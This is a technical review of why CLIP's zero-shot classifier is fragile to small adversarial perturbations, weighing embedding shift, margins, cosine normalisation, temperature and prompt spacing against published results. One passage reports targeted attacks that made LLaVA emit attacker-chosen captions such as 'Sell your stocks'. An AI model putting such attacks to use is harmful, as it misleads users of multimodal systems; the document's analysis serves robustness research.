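How far the image tokens move is a poor measure of how far CLIP's classification embedding moves, because that embedding comes from a separate vector, the class token. Mei and colleagues found that attacking the class token changed the image tokens much less than attacking the image tokens directly. Assuming that both attacks disturb their own targets equally, they derive that the first change is at most about 3/16 of the second in ViT-L/14.

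Moving the embedding far also doesn't always change the predicted label. Xing and colleagues' defence is in effect a label-free attack when it pushes a clean image away from its own embedding. With five steps and a budget of 4/255, it lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 59.69% to 34.00%. PGD, which uses the correct label, lowered it to about 1% with a quarter of the budget. The comparison favours PGD, because the defence used half as many steps and did not perturb images with a drift ratio of 0.2 or more. Still, we would expect this result if much of the movement were parallel to the class boundaries.

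Perturbations computed for other networks also move CLIP's embeddings. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, compared the embeddings of Tiny-ImageNet images with those of copies perturbed by the one-step attack FGSM. The cosine similarity between the two changed noticeably even for small perturbations. The distance between the average clean and average perturbed embeddings grew steadily with perturbation size. This distance understates how far individual embeddings move, because movements in opposite directions cancel in an average.

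Krakover and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by measuring how close an embedding was to where the shift should end. The detector reached an AUROC of 93.87% for FGSM and 89.21% for PGD, both with a budget of 8/255. It reached only 66.78% for DeepFool and 66.31% for Carlini–Wagner, which both look for the smallest perturbation that works. This suggests that the size of the shift depends on the size of the perturbation and on whether the attack succeeds. None of these perturbations was designed to fool CLIP, so the results do not show how far an attacker could move its embeddings.

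### Do attacks barely cross the boundary?

If successful attacks moved embeddings only just past the decision boundary, slightly larger margins might be enough to stop them. PGD gives some indication of how far embeddings can move, because it keeps raising the loss after the label changes, until it runs out of steps.

Perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 appear to be much larger than necessary to change CLIP's label. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepFool needed a median of only 0.20 grey levels to do so for CLIP's ViT-B/32. A budget of 1/255 is about five times that, and 4/255 is about twenty times. If the encoder responded linearly over this range, an attacker could move the embedding five or twenty times as far as needed to reach the boundary. These multiples are only rough, because the response is unlikely to stay linear and the median includes images that CLIP already misclassified.

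An embedding can move many times the margin without moving far, if the margin is tiny. So to judge how far it moved, we also need to compare how well attacked images match the wrong class with how well clean images match the right one.

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) examines a photograph of a valley that an attack made CLIP classify as a stupa, a Buddhist monument. It compares the image's embedding, before and after the attack, with the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 10,000 other words. For the clean image, similarity fell fairly steadily from the best-matching word down. For the attacked image, the wrong labels at the top had "abnormally high" similarities. This suggests that the attack moved the embedding well past the decision boundary, since barely crossing it would have left the wrong label just ahead of the right one, at an ordinary level of similarity. But this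 is a single image and may not be typical.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 512 clean ImageNet images with versions perturbed by AutoAttack. They measured the similarity of each to a prompt with no class name, "a photo of a." The two groups had clearly different distributions, so the attack had changed more than the order of the classes. (They have since withdrawn the claim that their defence resists attacks that take it into account. This doesn't affect the comparison, because they had attacked CLIP without the defence.)

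Fort's attack on out-of-distribution detection provides stronger evidence of overshoot. At 1/255, the perturbed CIFAR-10 image looked more typical of CIFAR-100 than the real CIFAR-100 image did in more than 90% of pairs. If the perturbed images had barely crossed the boundary, most real CIFAR-100 images would still have looked more typical. If typical leads are about the same size for both datasets, even doubling every CIFAR-10 image's initial lead would not have stopped most of these attacks. However, the test was small, and the task was to tell two datasets apart, not to choose a class.

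Adding random noise to attacked images also tests how far past the boundary their embeddings lie. If an embedding is almost exactly on the boundary, noise should return it to the correct side about half the time. But when Xing and colleagues added noise of up to 4/255 to images that PGD had perturbed by 1/255, accuracy rose only from 2.70% to 3.86%. Most of the attacked embeddings must therefore have been too far past the boundary for the noise to bring them back. That distance may still be small, because random noise moves an embedding only a little in any particular direction.

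These results make it unlikely that small margins alone explain why CLIP fails at 1/255. Margins could still help explain why CLIP is more fragile than a supervised classifier. That difference appears mainly at fractions of a grey level, where an attacker can move the embedding little farther than necessary, so the distance to the boundary matters more.

### Adversarially fine-tuned encoders

Xing and colleagues also measured the drift ratios of clean images in three adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. TeCoA and PMG-AFT were trained with class labels, while FARE used the label-free method of Schlarmann and colleagues. Xing and colleagues report that all three were less sensitive to random noise than the original CLIP "by orders of magnitude", and they believe this is the main reason for the models' robustness.

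The order of the three models fits that explanation. FARE remained more sensitive than the other two and was also less robust. Under PGD at 1/255, its average accuracy was 20.00%, compared with 26.54% for TeCoA and 28.76% for PMG-AFT. However, when Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on unperturbed images, its sensitivity to noise fell somewhat but its robust accuracy was almost unchanged, at 2.91% compared with 2.70% for the original.

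Worst-case sensitivity must have fallen less than average sensitivity, unless the fine-tuned models' margins also shrank a lot. To first order, making an encoder 100 times less sensitive has the same effect as making the attacker's budget 100 times smaller. An attack at 4/255 would then have the effect of a 0.04-grey-level attack on the original model, well below the 0.20 that DeepFool typically needed. Most correct answers should survive such an attack, but at 4/255 TeCoA's average accuracy fell from 40.25% to 6.51%, and FARE's from 51.02% to 1.50%.

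To test whether greater sensitivity explains CLIP's excess fragility, researchers would have to run the same label-free attack on CLIP and on a supervised encoder with the same architecture. They would need to scale both sets of embeddings to length 1, use the same budgets and number of steps, and measure the effect of random noise on the same images. No such comparison seems to have been published, so we can say that CLIP's encoder is very sensitive to attacks, but not that it is more sensitive than an ordinary classifier's.

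## Does comparing embeddings by cosine similarity make them fragile?

Comparing embeddings by cosine similarity does not by itself make CLIP fragile. If we stopped scaling a trained CLIP model's image embeddings to length 1, it would still give each image, attacked or not, the same label as before. Training with cosine similarity may have influenced what the encoder learned, but it had little effect on robustness in the closest available experiment, which used ordinary classifiers.

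### Why cosine similarity might be to blame

CLIP scales its image encoder's raw output, f(x), to length 1 to get the embedding z. The Jacobian of this division describes how z responds to a small movement of f(x):

(I − zzᵀ) / ‖f(x)‖

Here I is the identity matrix. The numerator removes any movement along z, which would only make the raw output longer or shorter. The denominator divides the remaining sideways movement by the length of the raw output.

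A sideways movement of a given size turns a short output further than a long one. A movement of 1 turns an output of length 10 by about 6 degrees and an output of length 2 by about 27 degrees. Because CLIP normalises its outputs and compares only their directions, modest movements would cause large changes in the embeddings if the raw outputs were short compared with how far an attacker can move them.

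An image's cosine similarities to different prompts also tend to be close together in CLIP, so the right prompt may score only a few hundredths higher than the next on a scale from −1 to 1. On this account, CLIP is fragile because normalisation magnifies small changes enough to exceed the small gaps between classes.

### Normalisation changes no labels

With fixed prompts, the class with the highest z·t_k also has the highest f(x)·t_k, because the two scores differ only by the positive factor ‖f(x)‖, which is the same for every class. Choosing the class with the highest f(x)·t_k is linear classification without bias terms (constants added to each class's score).

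The two rules agree on every image, perturbed or not, so the same perturbations fool both, and the smallest perturbation that works is the same size.

This may seem to contradict the Jacobian, which does grow as the raw output gets shorter. But without normalisation, the margin would be

f(x)·(t_y − t_j) = ‖f(x)‖ m

If the raw output is five times shorter, normalisation makes the embedding turn five times as far for the same raw movement. Without normalisation, the embedding would move no further, but the margin would be five times smaller, so the attacker gains equally either way. Even before normalisation, a short raw output is close to every class boundary because, without bias terms, all the boundaries pass through the origin. Normalisation turns this closeness into greater sensitivity.

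Scaling the prompt embeddings to length 1, by contrast, can change labels. Suppose two prompts point 60 degrees apart. If they have equal lengths, the boundary lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each. If one is twice as long, the boundary lies along the shorter one. Scaling the prompts therefore moves boundaries closer to some images and farther from others, and there is no obvious reason it should bring them closer on average.

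The narrow range of similarities doesn't show that CLIP is fragile either, because multiplying all the scores by 1,000 or adding 5 to each wouldn't change any label. Whether a lead of 0.02 is small depends on the distance between the two prompt embeddings. A narrow range could result from prompt embeddings that lie close together, but that would be a property of the prompts rather than of cosine similarity.

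### Temperature changes confidence, not the label

Before CLIP converts similarities into probabilities, it multiplies them by 1/τ, which is about 100 in the trained model. The table shows a made-up example in which an attacker gradually perturbs a picture of a dog and CLIP compares it with two prompts, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".

| Image | Similarity to dog | Similarity to cat | Probability of dog, factor 1 | Probability of dog, factor 100 | Label |
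|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 0.260 | 0.240 | 50.5% | 88.1% | dog |
| Slightly perturbed | 0.251 | 0.249 | 50.05% | 55.0% | dog |
| Further perturbed | 0.245 | 0.255 | 49.75% | 26.9% | cat |

With either factor, the label changes where the two similarities are equal, so the decision boundary is the same. The larger factor makes CLIP's confidence swing much more, which can make the model look unstable.

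The factor also affects the gradient. If p is the probability of the right class, the usual loss changes at a rate of (1 − p)/τ as the margin changes. For the unperturbed image, this rate is about 0.5 with a factor of 1 and about 12 with a factor of 100. PGD normally takes the same steps with either factor, because it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and with two prompts the factor doesn't change the signs. However, if the margin were 0.3 instead of 0.02, a factor of 100 would make 1 − p about 10⁻¹³, and PGD could then fail in the way Croce and Hein identified.

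Such failures can't make a model appear more fragile than it is, because an attack succeeds only if the label changes. Temperature therefore can't explain why attacks on CLIP succeed.

The scale-independent loss in AutoAttack avoids the problem altogether. It divides the lead of the right class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

−(s_y − max_{j≠y} s_j) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎)

Here s_y is the score of the right class, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 or adding a constant to all of them leaves this ratio unchanged, so neither the temperature nor the narrow range of similarities affects it. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP's ViT-L/14 with the usual loss and with a version of this loss that targets a particular wrong class. With perturbations limited to 2/255, accuracy was 0.0% on 13 of 14 datasets and 0.1% on the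 other.

### Are images with short raw outputs easier to attack?

The Jacobian of normalisation suggests that, within one encoder, images with shorter raw outputs should be easier to attack, provided that an attacker can move those outputs as far as longer ones. No published measurement seems to test this hypothesis on CLIP.

Comparing the average length of raw outputs between encoders would not test whether cosine similarity makes embeddings fragile. If we multiplied the weights of CLIP's last linear layer by ten, every raw output would be ten times as long and would move ten times as far under attack, but the normalized embeddings and CLIP's robustness would stay the same.

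Length does seem to carry information about an image, at least in other networks. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama et al., 2025) studied SimCLR and SimSiam, which train a network to give altered copies of the same image similar embeddings. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, raw outputs were substantially shorter for images from CIFAR-100. The accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification also rose steadily with length.

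Their explanation starts from the gradient of cosine similarity, which contains the same Jacobian. If φ is the angle between two embeddings, the gradient with respect to one raw output is perpendicular to that output and has size sin φ / ‖f(x)‖. A perpendicular step lengthens the output, because the new vector is the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose legs are the old vector and the step. Images that resemble many training images receive the most of these steps, so their outputs should grow the most. In practice the growth is less regular, because all images share the same weights and because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, tends to shorten the outputs.

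If CLIP behaves similarly, its shortest outputs come from unfamiliar images, which it is more likely to misclassify. These images probably have small margins too, so finding that they are easier to attack would not show that the short outputs were responsible. A fairer test would compare correctly classified images whose embeddings are equally far from the nearest boundary on the sphere but whose raw outputs differ in length. It would also need to measure how far an attack moves the raw outputs, because short outputs might move less.

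### Replacing the last layer of an ordinary classifier

We can test whether cosine similarity does harm during training by training the same network with and without it. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, using ordinary image classifiers rather than CLIP. In one version, they scaled the image features and class weights to length 1 and removed the bias terms, which gives CLIP's decision rule. During training they also multiplied the cosines by 15 and subtracted 0.2 from the cosine of the right class, which forces the network to separate the classes more clearly.

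Pang and colleagues trained a convolutional network, WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 8/255. Under 20 steps of PGD, the ordinary version was 53.97% accurate and the cosine version 59.36%, so cosine similarity appeared to help. But this attack used the plain cosines, without the factor of 15. When the researchers attacked the same cosine model with its own training loss, including the factor and the subtraction, its accuracy fell to 55.25%, eliminating about three-quarters of its advantage.

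It is therefore safer to compare each version's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. The table gives this figure for three training methods. ALP and TRADES are variants of adversarial training that also penalise differences between a network's outputs for an image and its perturbed copy.

| Training method | Ordinary last layer | Cosine last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.23% | 52.54% |
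| ALP | 49.55% | 48.64% |
| TRADES | 53.58% | 53.50% |

The differences are small and go in both directions. Pang and colleagues conclude that the cosine version generally improves robustness, and on ImageNet it raised accuracy under PGD by six to eight percentage points. That gain may also be partly an artefact, if PGD with plain cosines was as weak an attack there as on CIFAR-10. These results give no evidence that cosine similarity makes a classifier substantially more fragile.

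The experiment is limited as evidence about the original CLIP because all its networks trained on perturbed images, which CLIP did not. Better evidence would need a comparison between networks trained only on unperturbed images. The added separation between classes may also have compensated for some harm done by normalisation. However, Pang and colleagues trained another version with normalised features and weights but without the added separation. It was 58.95% accurate under the weaker 20-step PGD, almost the same as the full version, so the separation probably did not hide a large loss.

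### Why normalisation can make short attacks stronger

Normalisation can still help an attacker find a harmful perturbation in fewer steps. Pang and colleagues showed this on a WRN-34-10 with an ordinary last layer and ordinary training. They left the network unchanged and normalised the features only in the loss that the attack tried to raise. After one step of PGD, accuracy was 62.89% with normalisation and 67.09% without. After two steps, it was 33.75% with normalisation and 50.37% without.

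The gradient of the unnormalised margin shows why:

∇(‖f(x)‖ m) = m ∇‖f(x)‖ + ‖f(x)‖ ∇m

The first term leads the attacker to shorten the raw output, which reduces the score difference but can never reverse its sign. Normalisation removes this term, so the attacker uses the whole perturbation budget to change the output's direction. The attacker's advantage from normalisation should shrink as the image approaches the boundary, because m goes to zero there and the first term disappears even without normalisation.

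Attacks on CLIP get this benefit automatically, but attacks on ordinary classifiers usually do not. Comparisons that use only one or two attack steps may therefore exaggerate how much more fragile CLIP is. The DeepFool medians in the RoZ benchmark should be less affected, because DeepFool recomputes its direction until the image crosses the decision boundary.

### Attacks that bypass cosine similarity

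LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP's image encoder without cosine similarity. They pass unnormalised vectors from the encoder to a language model, and LLaVA takes them from the second-to-last layer, before CLIP computes the output that it would normalise. If cosine similarity were necessary for CLIP's fragility, these systems should be much harder to fool.

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA and OpenFlamingo by making the correct captions or answers less likely, an objective that contains no cosine similarity. At 2/255, LLaVA's caption score on COCO fell from 115.5 to 4.0, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 79.7 to 1.5. With a longer attack of 10,000 steps, they also tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen captions, such as "Sell your stocks", on 25 images each. All 150 attempts succeeded at 2/255. These results show that the fragility doesn't depend on CLIP's final cosine comparison, but they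 don't rule out a role for other normalisation, because the encoder and the language models also contain normalisation layers.

Label-free attacks give similar evidence. Xing and colleagues' defence uses one that maximises the Euclidean distance between raw outputs. They added a threshold to it because pushing clean images away from their embeddings risks lowering CLIP's accuracy on them. Any such loss must come from changes in direction, since changing only an embedding's length cannot change the predicted label.

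Models that use cosine similarity can also be much more robust than CLIP. Adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP still choose the prompt with the highest cosine similarity, but Schlarmann and colleagues found them 42% to 46% accurate on average at 2/255, where the original scored 0.0%. Supervised contrastive training, which places images of the same class close together on the same kind of sphere, doesn't consistently make networks less robust either.

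Cosine similarity could still affect how fragile CLIP is through training. As the gradient formula shows, images with long raw outputs produce smaller updates, so the encoder learns less from them. It is unclear whether this makes the encoder more or less sensitive to small perturbations. Researchers could test this by training CLIP twice on the same image–text pairs, once with cosine similarity and once with unnormalised dot products, and comparing the smallest perturbations that change each model's labels.

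## Are the class prompts too close together?

CLIP's class prompts are close together, and a typical image matches the right prompt only slightly better than the best wrong one. But closeness alone doesn't make an image easier to misclassify, because two prompts can move closer together without moving the boundary between them. When researchers changed the prompts and kept the image encoder fixed, the smallest perturbation that changes CLIP's label stayed almost the same. So the prompts probably account for only a small part of CLIP's fragility.

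### How small the margins are

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured the cosine similarity between images and prompts in CLIP's ViT-B/32, using 15 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. It averaged 0.20 over all image-prompt pairs and 0.26 over the matching pairs. The wrong pairs must therefore average a little under 0.20, about 0.06 less than the matching pairs. But whether CLIP picks the right label depends on the wrong prompt most similar to the image. The right prompt's lead over that prompt, called the similarity margin, had a median of only 0.005.

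The low similarities largely reflect an offset between image and text embeddings, and they are not a problem in themselves because only the differences between scores affect the label. The small margin is more serious, but it may overstate the problem. The median appears to include misclassified images, whose margins are negative, so a typical correctly classified image must have a larger margin. CIFAR-100's images are also tiny and have been enlarged, which may make them harder to match than ordinary photographs.

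Ren and colleagues were studying what happens when users add classes, not adversarial attacks. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *MF-CLIP*, make the connection to attacks: they argue that models with smaller margins are generally more vulnerable because a smaller perturbation can cross the boundary. In their view, CLIP's margins are narrow within specialised subjects because its training had to cover so many others. Their plot of image embeddings for 37 breeds of pet shows clearly separate groups of cats and dogs, but little space between the breeds in each group. (The plot flattens the embeddings into two dimensions with a method called t-SNE, which can distort distances.)

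### How margins shrink as classes are added

With more than two classes, the margin is

m = z·t_y − max_{j≠y} z·t_j

Adding a class can't lower the maximum, so every image's margin shrinks or stays the same as the list of classes grows.

Ren and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy using CIFAR-100's own division into 20 groups of five classes. CLIP's ViT-B/32 was 81.2% accurate on insects when choosing among only the five insect classes. When they added the other 95 classes as possible answers, accuracy on the same images fell to 57.0%. Averaged over the steps at which they added classes, accuracy fell by 21.08 percentage points for medium-sized mammals but by only 0.53 for flowers. Classes in the same group also had higher similarities to each other's images and smaller margins.

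Adding a few well-chosen words as classes can lower accuracy even more. Ren and colleagues searched a dictionary of nouns for the three that would cause CLIP the most errors on CIFAR-10, and found "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" (the horse family). With the images unchanged, adding these classes lowered accuracy by 52.7 percentage points.

CLIP's accuracy depends on which wrong answers it can choose from. To find out whether the choice of wrong answers also makes images easier to attack, we need to convert margins into distances.

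### Two prompts

Suppose the prompts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or 0.632. If a picture of a dog has a margin of 0.02, its embedding is 0.02 / 0.632 = 0.032 from the boundary, or about 1.8 degrees.

If we move the two prompts towards each other by equal amounts along the sphere, the line between them keeps its direction. The table shows the effect on the same image.

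| Similarity between the prompts | Distance between the prompts | Margin | Distance from image to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.265 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 0.8 | 0.632 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| 0.95 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 0.992 | 0.126 | 0.004 | 0.032 |

The margin shrinks to a tenth of its largest value, but the boundary doesn't move. An attacker needs exactly the same perturbation in all four cases. The reason is that the distance to the boundary can be written as

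m / ‖t_y − t_j‖ = z·v, where v = (t_y − t_j) / ‖t_y − t_j‖

Here v is the direction from the wrong prompt to the right one. The product z·v is the part of the image embedding z along this direction, and it doesn't include the distance between the prompts. An image is close to the boundary when only a small part of its embedding distinguishes the two classes.

The same conversion turns the median margin of 0.005 into a distance from the boundary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.779 between the CIFAR-100 prompts in ViT-B/32. At that similarity, the image is about 0.0075 from the boundary, or 0.43 degrees. If the best wrong prompt is closer than average, with a similarity of 0.9, the distance is 0.011, or 0.64 degrees. In that case, only about 1% of the embedding's length lies along the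 direction that separates the right prompt from the closest wrong one.

This distance is short, but its effect depends on the direction in which the embedding moves. ViT-B/32's embeddings have 512 coordinates, so if the embedding in the dog example moved by 0.2 in a random direction, it would typically move only 0.2/√512, or 0.009, towards or away from the boundary, too little to change the label. An attacker who could push it straight along −v would need to move it only 0.032.

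### Many prompts

With many classes, the nearest boundary may not belong to the highest-scoring wrong prompt. Suppose one wrong prompt has a similarity of 0.95 to the right prompt and scores 0.010 below it on the image, while another has a similarity of 0.5 and scores 0.025 below it. The first boundary is 0.032 away from the image embedding and the second is 0.025 away, so the embedding can reach the second boundary with a smaller move, even though that prompt has the larger margin.

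Closeness alone is harmless with many prompts too, as long as it comes from a component they all share. Subtracting the same vector c from every prompt embedding lowers all the scores for an image by z·c, so their order stays the same. If c is the average of the prompt embeddings, the shifted embeddings for 100 classes would have an average cosine similarity of about −0.01, provided they have similar lengths. Subtracting the average could therefore reduce the average similarity from 0.78 to almost zero without changing CLIP's answer for any image, attacked or not.

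Much of the closeness probably comes from a shared component. Li and colleagues found that even random Wikipedia sentences had a high average similarity in CLIP's text encoders, so neither the common template nor the choice of classes can be the main cause.

Similar prompts can still be a warning sign, because they often name things that look alike. The prompts for "sofa" and "couch", for example, are close together, but the two classes are hard to separate because no feature of the image favors one word over the other. The image embedding has only a very small component along the direction between the prompts, so it is close to the boundary, and moving the prompts farther apart along that direction wouldn't increase that distance.

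With many classes, prompts can move by different amounts or in different directions, which moves the boundaries between classes. Better prompts could help without being farther apart, by separating classes along directions in which their images already differ and by avoiding directions in which the encoder is especially sensitive.

### Does prompt similarity predict the effect of an attack?

Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *TIMA* that the more similar two prompts are, the lower the logit margin tends to be (correlation −0.685). They tested TeCoA, an adversarially fine-tuned model, using the right prompt and the most confusing wrong one for each image, and measured the margin after an attack at 8/255.

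They conclude that classes with similar prompts suffer larger reductions in margin. But the sign of the correlation doesn't support this, because their margin is the reverse of the usual one:

γ = max_k z′·t_k − z′·t_c

Here z′ is the embedding of the attacked image and t_c is the right prompt. The quantity γ is the wrong prompt's lead over the right one after the attack, not the change in that lead caused by the attack. It is positive when the attack has succeeded. A negative correlation therefore means that the wrong prompt's lead was smaller when the two prompts were more similar.

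Geometry alone could produce much of this pattern. The lead γ equals the distance between the prompts, ‖t_k − t_c‖, multiplied by how far the embedding has moved past the boundary. Suppose every attacked embedding ended up exactly 0.1 past the boundary. With a prompt similarity of 0.6, γ would be 0.089, and with a similarity of 0.9 it would be 0.045. Prompt similarity and γ would have a strong negative correlation even though every embedding had crossed its boundary by the same amount. Dividing γ by the distance between the prompts would remove this effect, but Ma and colleagues correlate γ itself.

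The training loss designed in response has the same problem. It is meant to separate similar classes by a larger margin, but it subtracts m from the image's similarity to the right prompt and m·s from its similarity to a confusing wrong prompt, where m is a constant and s is the similarity between the two prompts. The right prompt therefore has to score higher by at least m(1 − s), which is smaller for similar prompts. At m = 0.10, the value used, the required lead is 0.02 when the prompts' similarity is 0.8 and 0.005 when it is 0.95. If the loss improves robustness, it doesn't do so by requiring more separation between similar classes.

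### Spreading the prompts before training an image encoder

Li and colleagues tried to make prompts more useful as fixed targets for adversarial training. Their method, LAAT, finds the centre of the prompt embeddings and multiplies every prompt's angle from that centre by the same factor, so that the most distant prompt is at 90 degrees. This reduced the average similarity between CIFAR-100 prompts from 0.70–0.78 to 0.20–0.25, depending on the text encoder.

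Li and colleagues tested the original prompts by adversarially training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 to match its output for each image to the prompt for the correct class. The network learned slowly, and after 200 passes through the data its accuracy was far below that of a network trained with targets placed as far apart as possible. With the expanded prompts, robust accuracy came close to that of the network with the widely spaced targets. Their explanation is that close prompts lie nearer the decision boundary and leave more room for adversarial examples.

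A simpler explanation is that when the prompts are close, the network can score well without telling the classes apart. The loss in this experiment rewarded only similarity to the right prompt. If 100 prompts have an average similarity of 0.75 to one another, a network that outputs their common centre for every image gets an average similarity of about 0.87 to the right prompt, out of a possible 1. If the prompts have an average similarity of 0.2, the same approach gets only about 0.46. Li and colleagues' final loss supports this explanation because it compares the right prompt with the wrong ones, and they report that this helps when prompts are close.

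The experiment therefore shows that close prompts can be poor training targets under that loss, but not that they make a trained CLIP fragile. If all prompts were at the same angle from their centre, LAAT's expansion would not move any boundary of an existing model, because the difference between any two prompts would become longer but keep its direction, as in the dog and cat example. In practice the angles vary, so some boundaries would shift, but not necessarily away from the images.

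Ma and colleagues compared LAAT with other methods by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, with a budget of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy on 14 datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet. Their own method, TIMA, spreads the text embeddings apart while trying to preserve their meaning, and also uses the margin loss described above.

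| Model | Unperturbed | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 67.76% | 8.37% | 6.57% |
| TeCoA | 53.81% | 28.00% | 8.35% |
| PMG-AFT | 56.23% | 29.89% | 5.43% |
| LAAT | 47.78% | 26.05% | 11.70% |
| TIMA | 59.31% | 32.69% | 21.65% |

LAAT has the most widely spread prompts by design, but it was less accurate than TeCoA on unperturbed images and at 1/255, and more accurate only at 8/255. Ma and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy on unperturbed images to spreading the prompts apart, which they say disturbs the relations between classes such as cats and dogs. But LAAT and TeCoA also use different losses, so we can't tell how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the prompts.

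The results at 8/255 are somewhat suspect. Original CLIP's accuracy rose from 3.95% at 1/255 to 10.10% at 8/255 on Food101, and from 2.72% to 4.91% on Oxford Pets. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a fully effective attack could not leave accuracy higher at the larger budget. The attack at 8/255 must have missed some perturbations that work, and it may have missed more of them on some models than on others.

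### Separating the text change from the rest

Ma and colleagues also added each half of TIMA to TeCoA separately. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 with the text change alone, the margin loss alone, and both.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 7.06% | 3.95% | 40.93% | 1.85% |
| TeCoA with spread text embeddings | 23.62% | 14.08% | 48.97% | 5.64% |
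| TeCoA with the margin loss | 31.56% | 17.44% | 67.11% | 12.77% |
| TIMA (both) | 32.45% | 14.38% | 73.84% | 10.21% |

Spreading the text embeddings apart raised robust accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points and changed accuracy on unperturbed images by less than one point. This is the best evidence that the arrangement of the prompts matters. But the margin loss helped more on all four datasets, and adding prompt spreading to it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

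Changing the text embeddings also changed the image encoder, which was being trained to match them. The gain could therefore come from longer distances to the boundaries, a less sensitive encoder, or both. To separate these two causes, Ma and colleagues would have had to attack the same trained image encoder twice, once with each set of text embeddings.

The TIMA paper also compares TIMA and TeCoA after fine-tuning without adversarial images. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, TIMA averaged 11.72% accuracy and TeCoA only 0.87%, which the paper presents as robustness that emerges without adversarial training. However, the original CLIP scored 8.37% at the same budget in the paper's main comparison. If the two attacks were equally strong, TIMA gained only about three points over the original CLIP, and most of its advantage over TeCoA comes from the damage that ordinary fine-tuning did to TeCoA.

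Dong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, likewise object to keeping the text embeddings fixed during adversarial fine-tuning. They train the last layer of the text encoder along with the image encoder, and they teach the model broader categories such as "canine" as well as individual classes. At 1/255, their model averaged 44.34% accuracy over 15 datasets, compared with 38.91% for TeCoA and 43.88% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Because they changed the text, the image training and the distance measure together, we can't tell how much the text contributed.

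### Changing only the prompts

Prompt tuning is a better test because it can leave the image encoder unchanged. It replaces the handwritten "a photo of a" before each class name with vectors learned in training.

CoOp, an early prompt-tuning method, shows how far this can spread the prompts. Ren and colleagues applied it to CLIP's ViT-B/16 with 16 training images per class, and measured the spread of the prompts on CIFAR-100 with

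log E[exp(−2‖t_i − t_j‖²)]

where E is the average over pairs of prompts. A lower value means that the prompts are farther apart. CoOp lowered it from −0.97 to −3.16. If all pairs were equally far apart, these values would correspond to similarities of 0.76 and 0.21, so CoOp spread the prompts about as widely as LAAT does.

But this did little to protect CLIP from additional classes. With ordinary prompts, accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over the stages of adding classes and their images, was 7.1 percentage points lower than within the separate groups. With CoOp, it was 6.7 points lower. SLIP, a relative of CLIP with widely spread text embeddings, lost 12.8 points, though Ren and colleagues point out that it had less training data. They conclude that spreading the text embeddings is critical for stability, but based on these results, spreading them seems to achieve little on its own.

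CoOp doesn't seem to protect against adversarial attacks either. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) describes standard prompt-tuning methods as still vulnerable and presents adversarial prompt tuning (APT) as the remedy. APT adds attacked images to the tuning process.

*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes a related method, AdvPT, which keeps the image encoder frozen. AdvPT first uses the encoder to compute embeddings of attacked images and stores them. Training then adjusts only the prompt vectors, without using the encoder, so that each class's text embedding matches the stored embeddings of its attacked images. *MoAPT* (2025) groups APT and AdvPT as methods that defend against image attacks by tuning the text prompt.

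According to *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024), such methods can improve robustness but neglect overfitting, so the prompts may adapt too closely to the images and attacks used for tuning. This matters for AdvPT because its stored embeddings show where one particular attack moved the images. Su and Balogh's correction raised accuracy above its level on unperturbed images, which showed that this movement can contain information about the right label. Tuning might fit the prompts to that information without moving the boundaries far enough to stop a new attack. A gain in robust accuracy is therefore evidence about the prompts only if the attacker computes new perturbations against the tuned prompts.

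### CLIP-Auto and the smallest successful perturbation

The RoZ benchmark includes such a test. Wang and colleagues built CLIP-Auto, which keeps CLIP's image encoder but adds learned words to the class names. A gradient-guided search replaces one word at a time with the candidate that gives the lowest classification loss, and CLIP-Auto then combines several of the resulting prompts. Wang and colleagues attacked each version separately with DeepFool. The table gives the median size of the smallest perturbation DeepFool found on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the accuracy on unperturbed images.

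| Image encoder | Perturbation, CLIP | Perturbation, CLIP-Auto | Accuracy, CLIP | Accuracy, CLIP-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 59.85% | 61.78% |
| ResNet101 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 62.32% | 63.83% |
| ResNet50x4 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 66.28% | 66.48% |
| ResNet50x16 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 70.67% | 70.81% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 63.40% | 65.16% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 66.94% | 69.51% |

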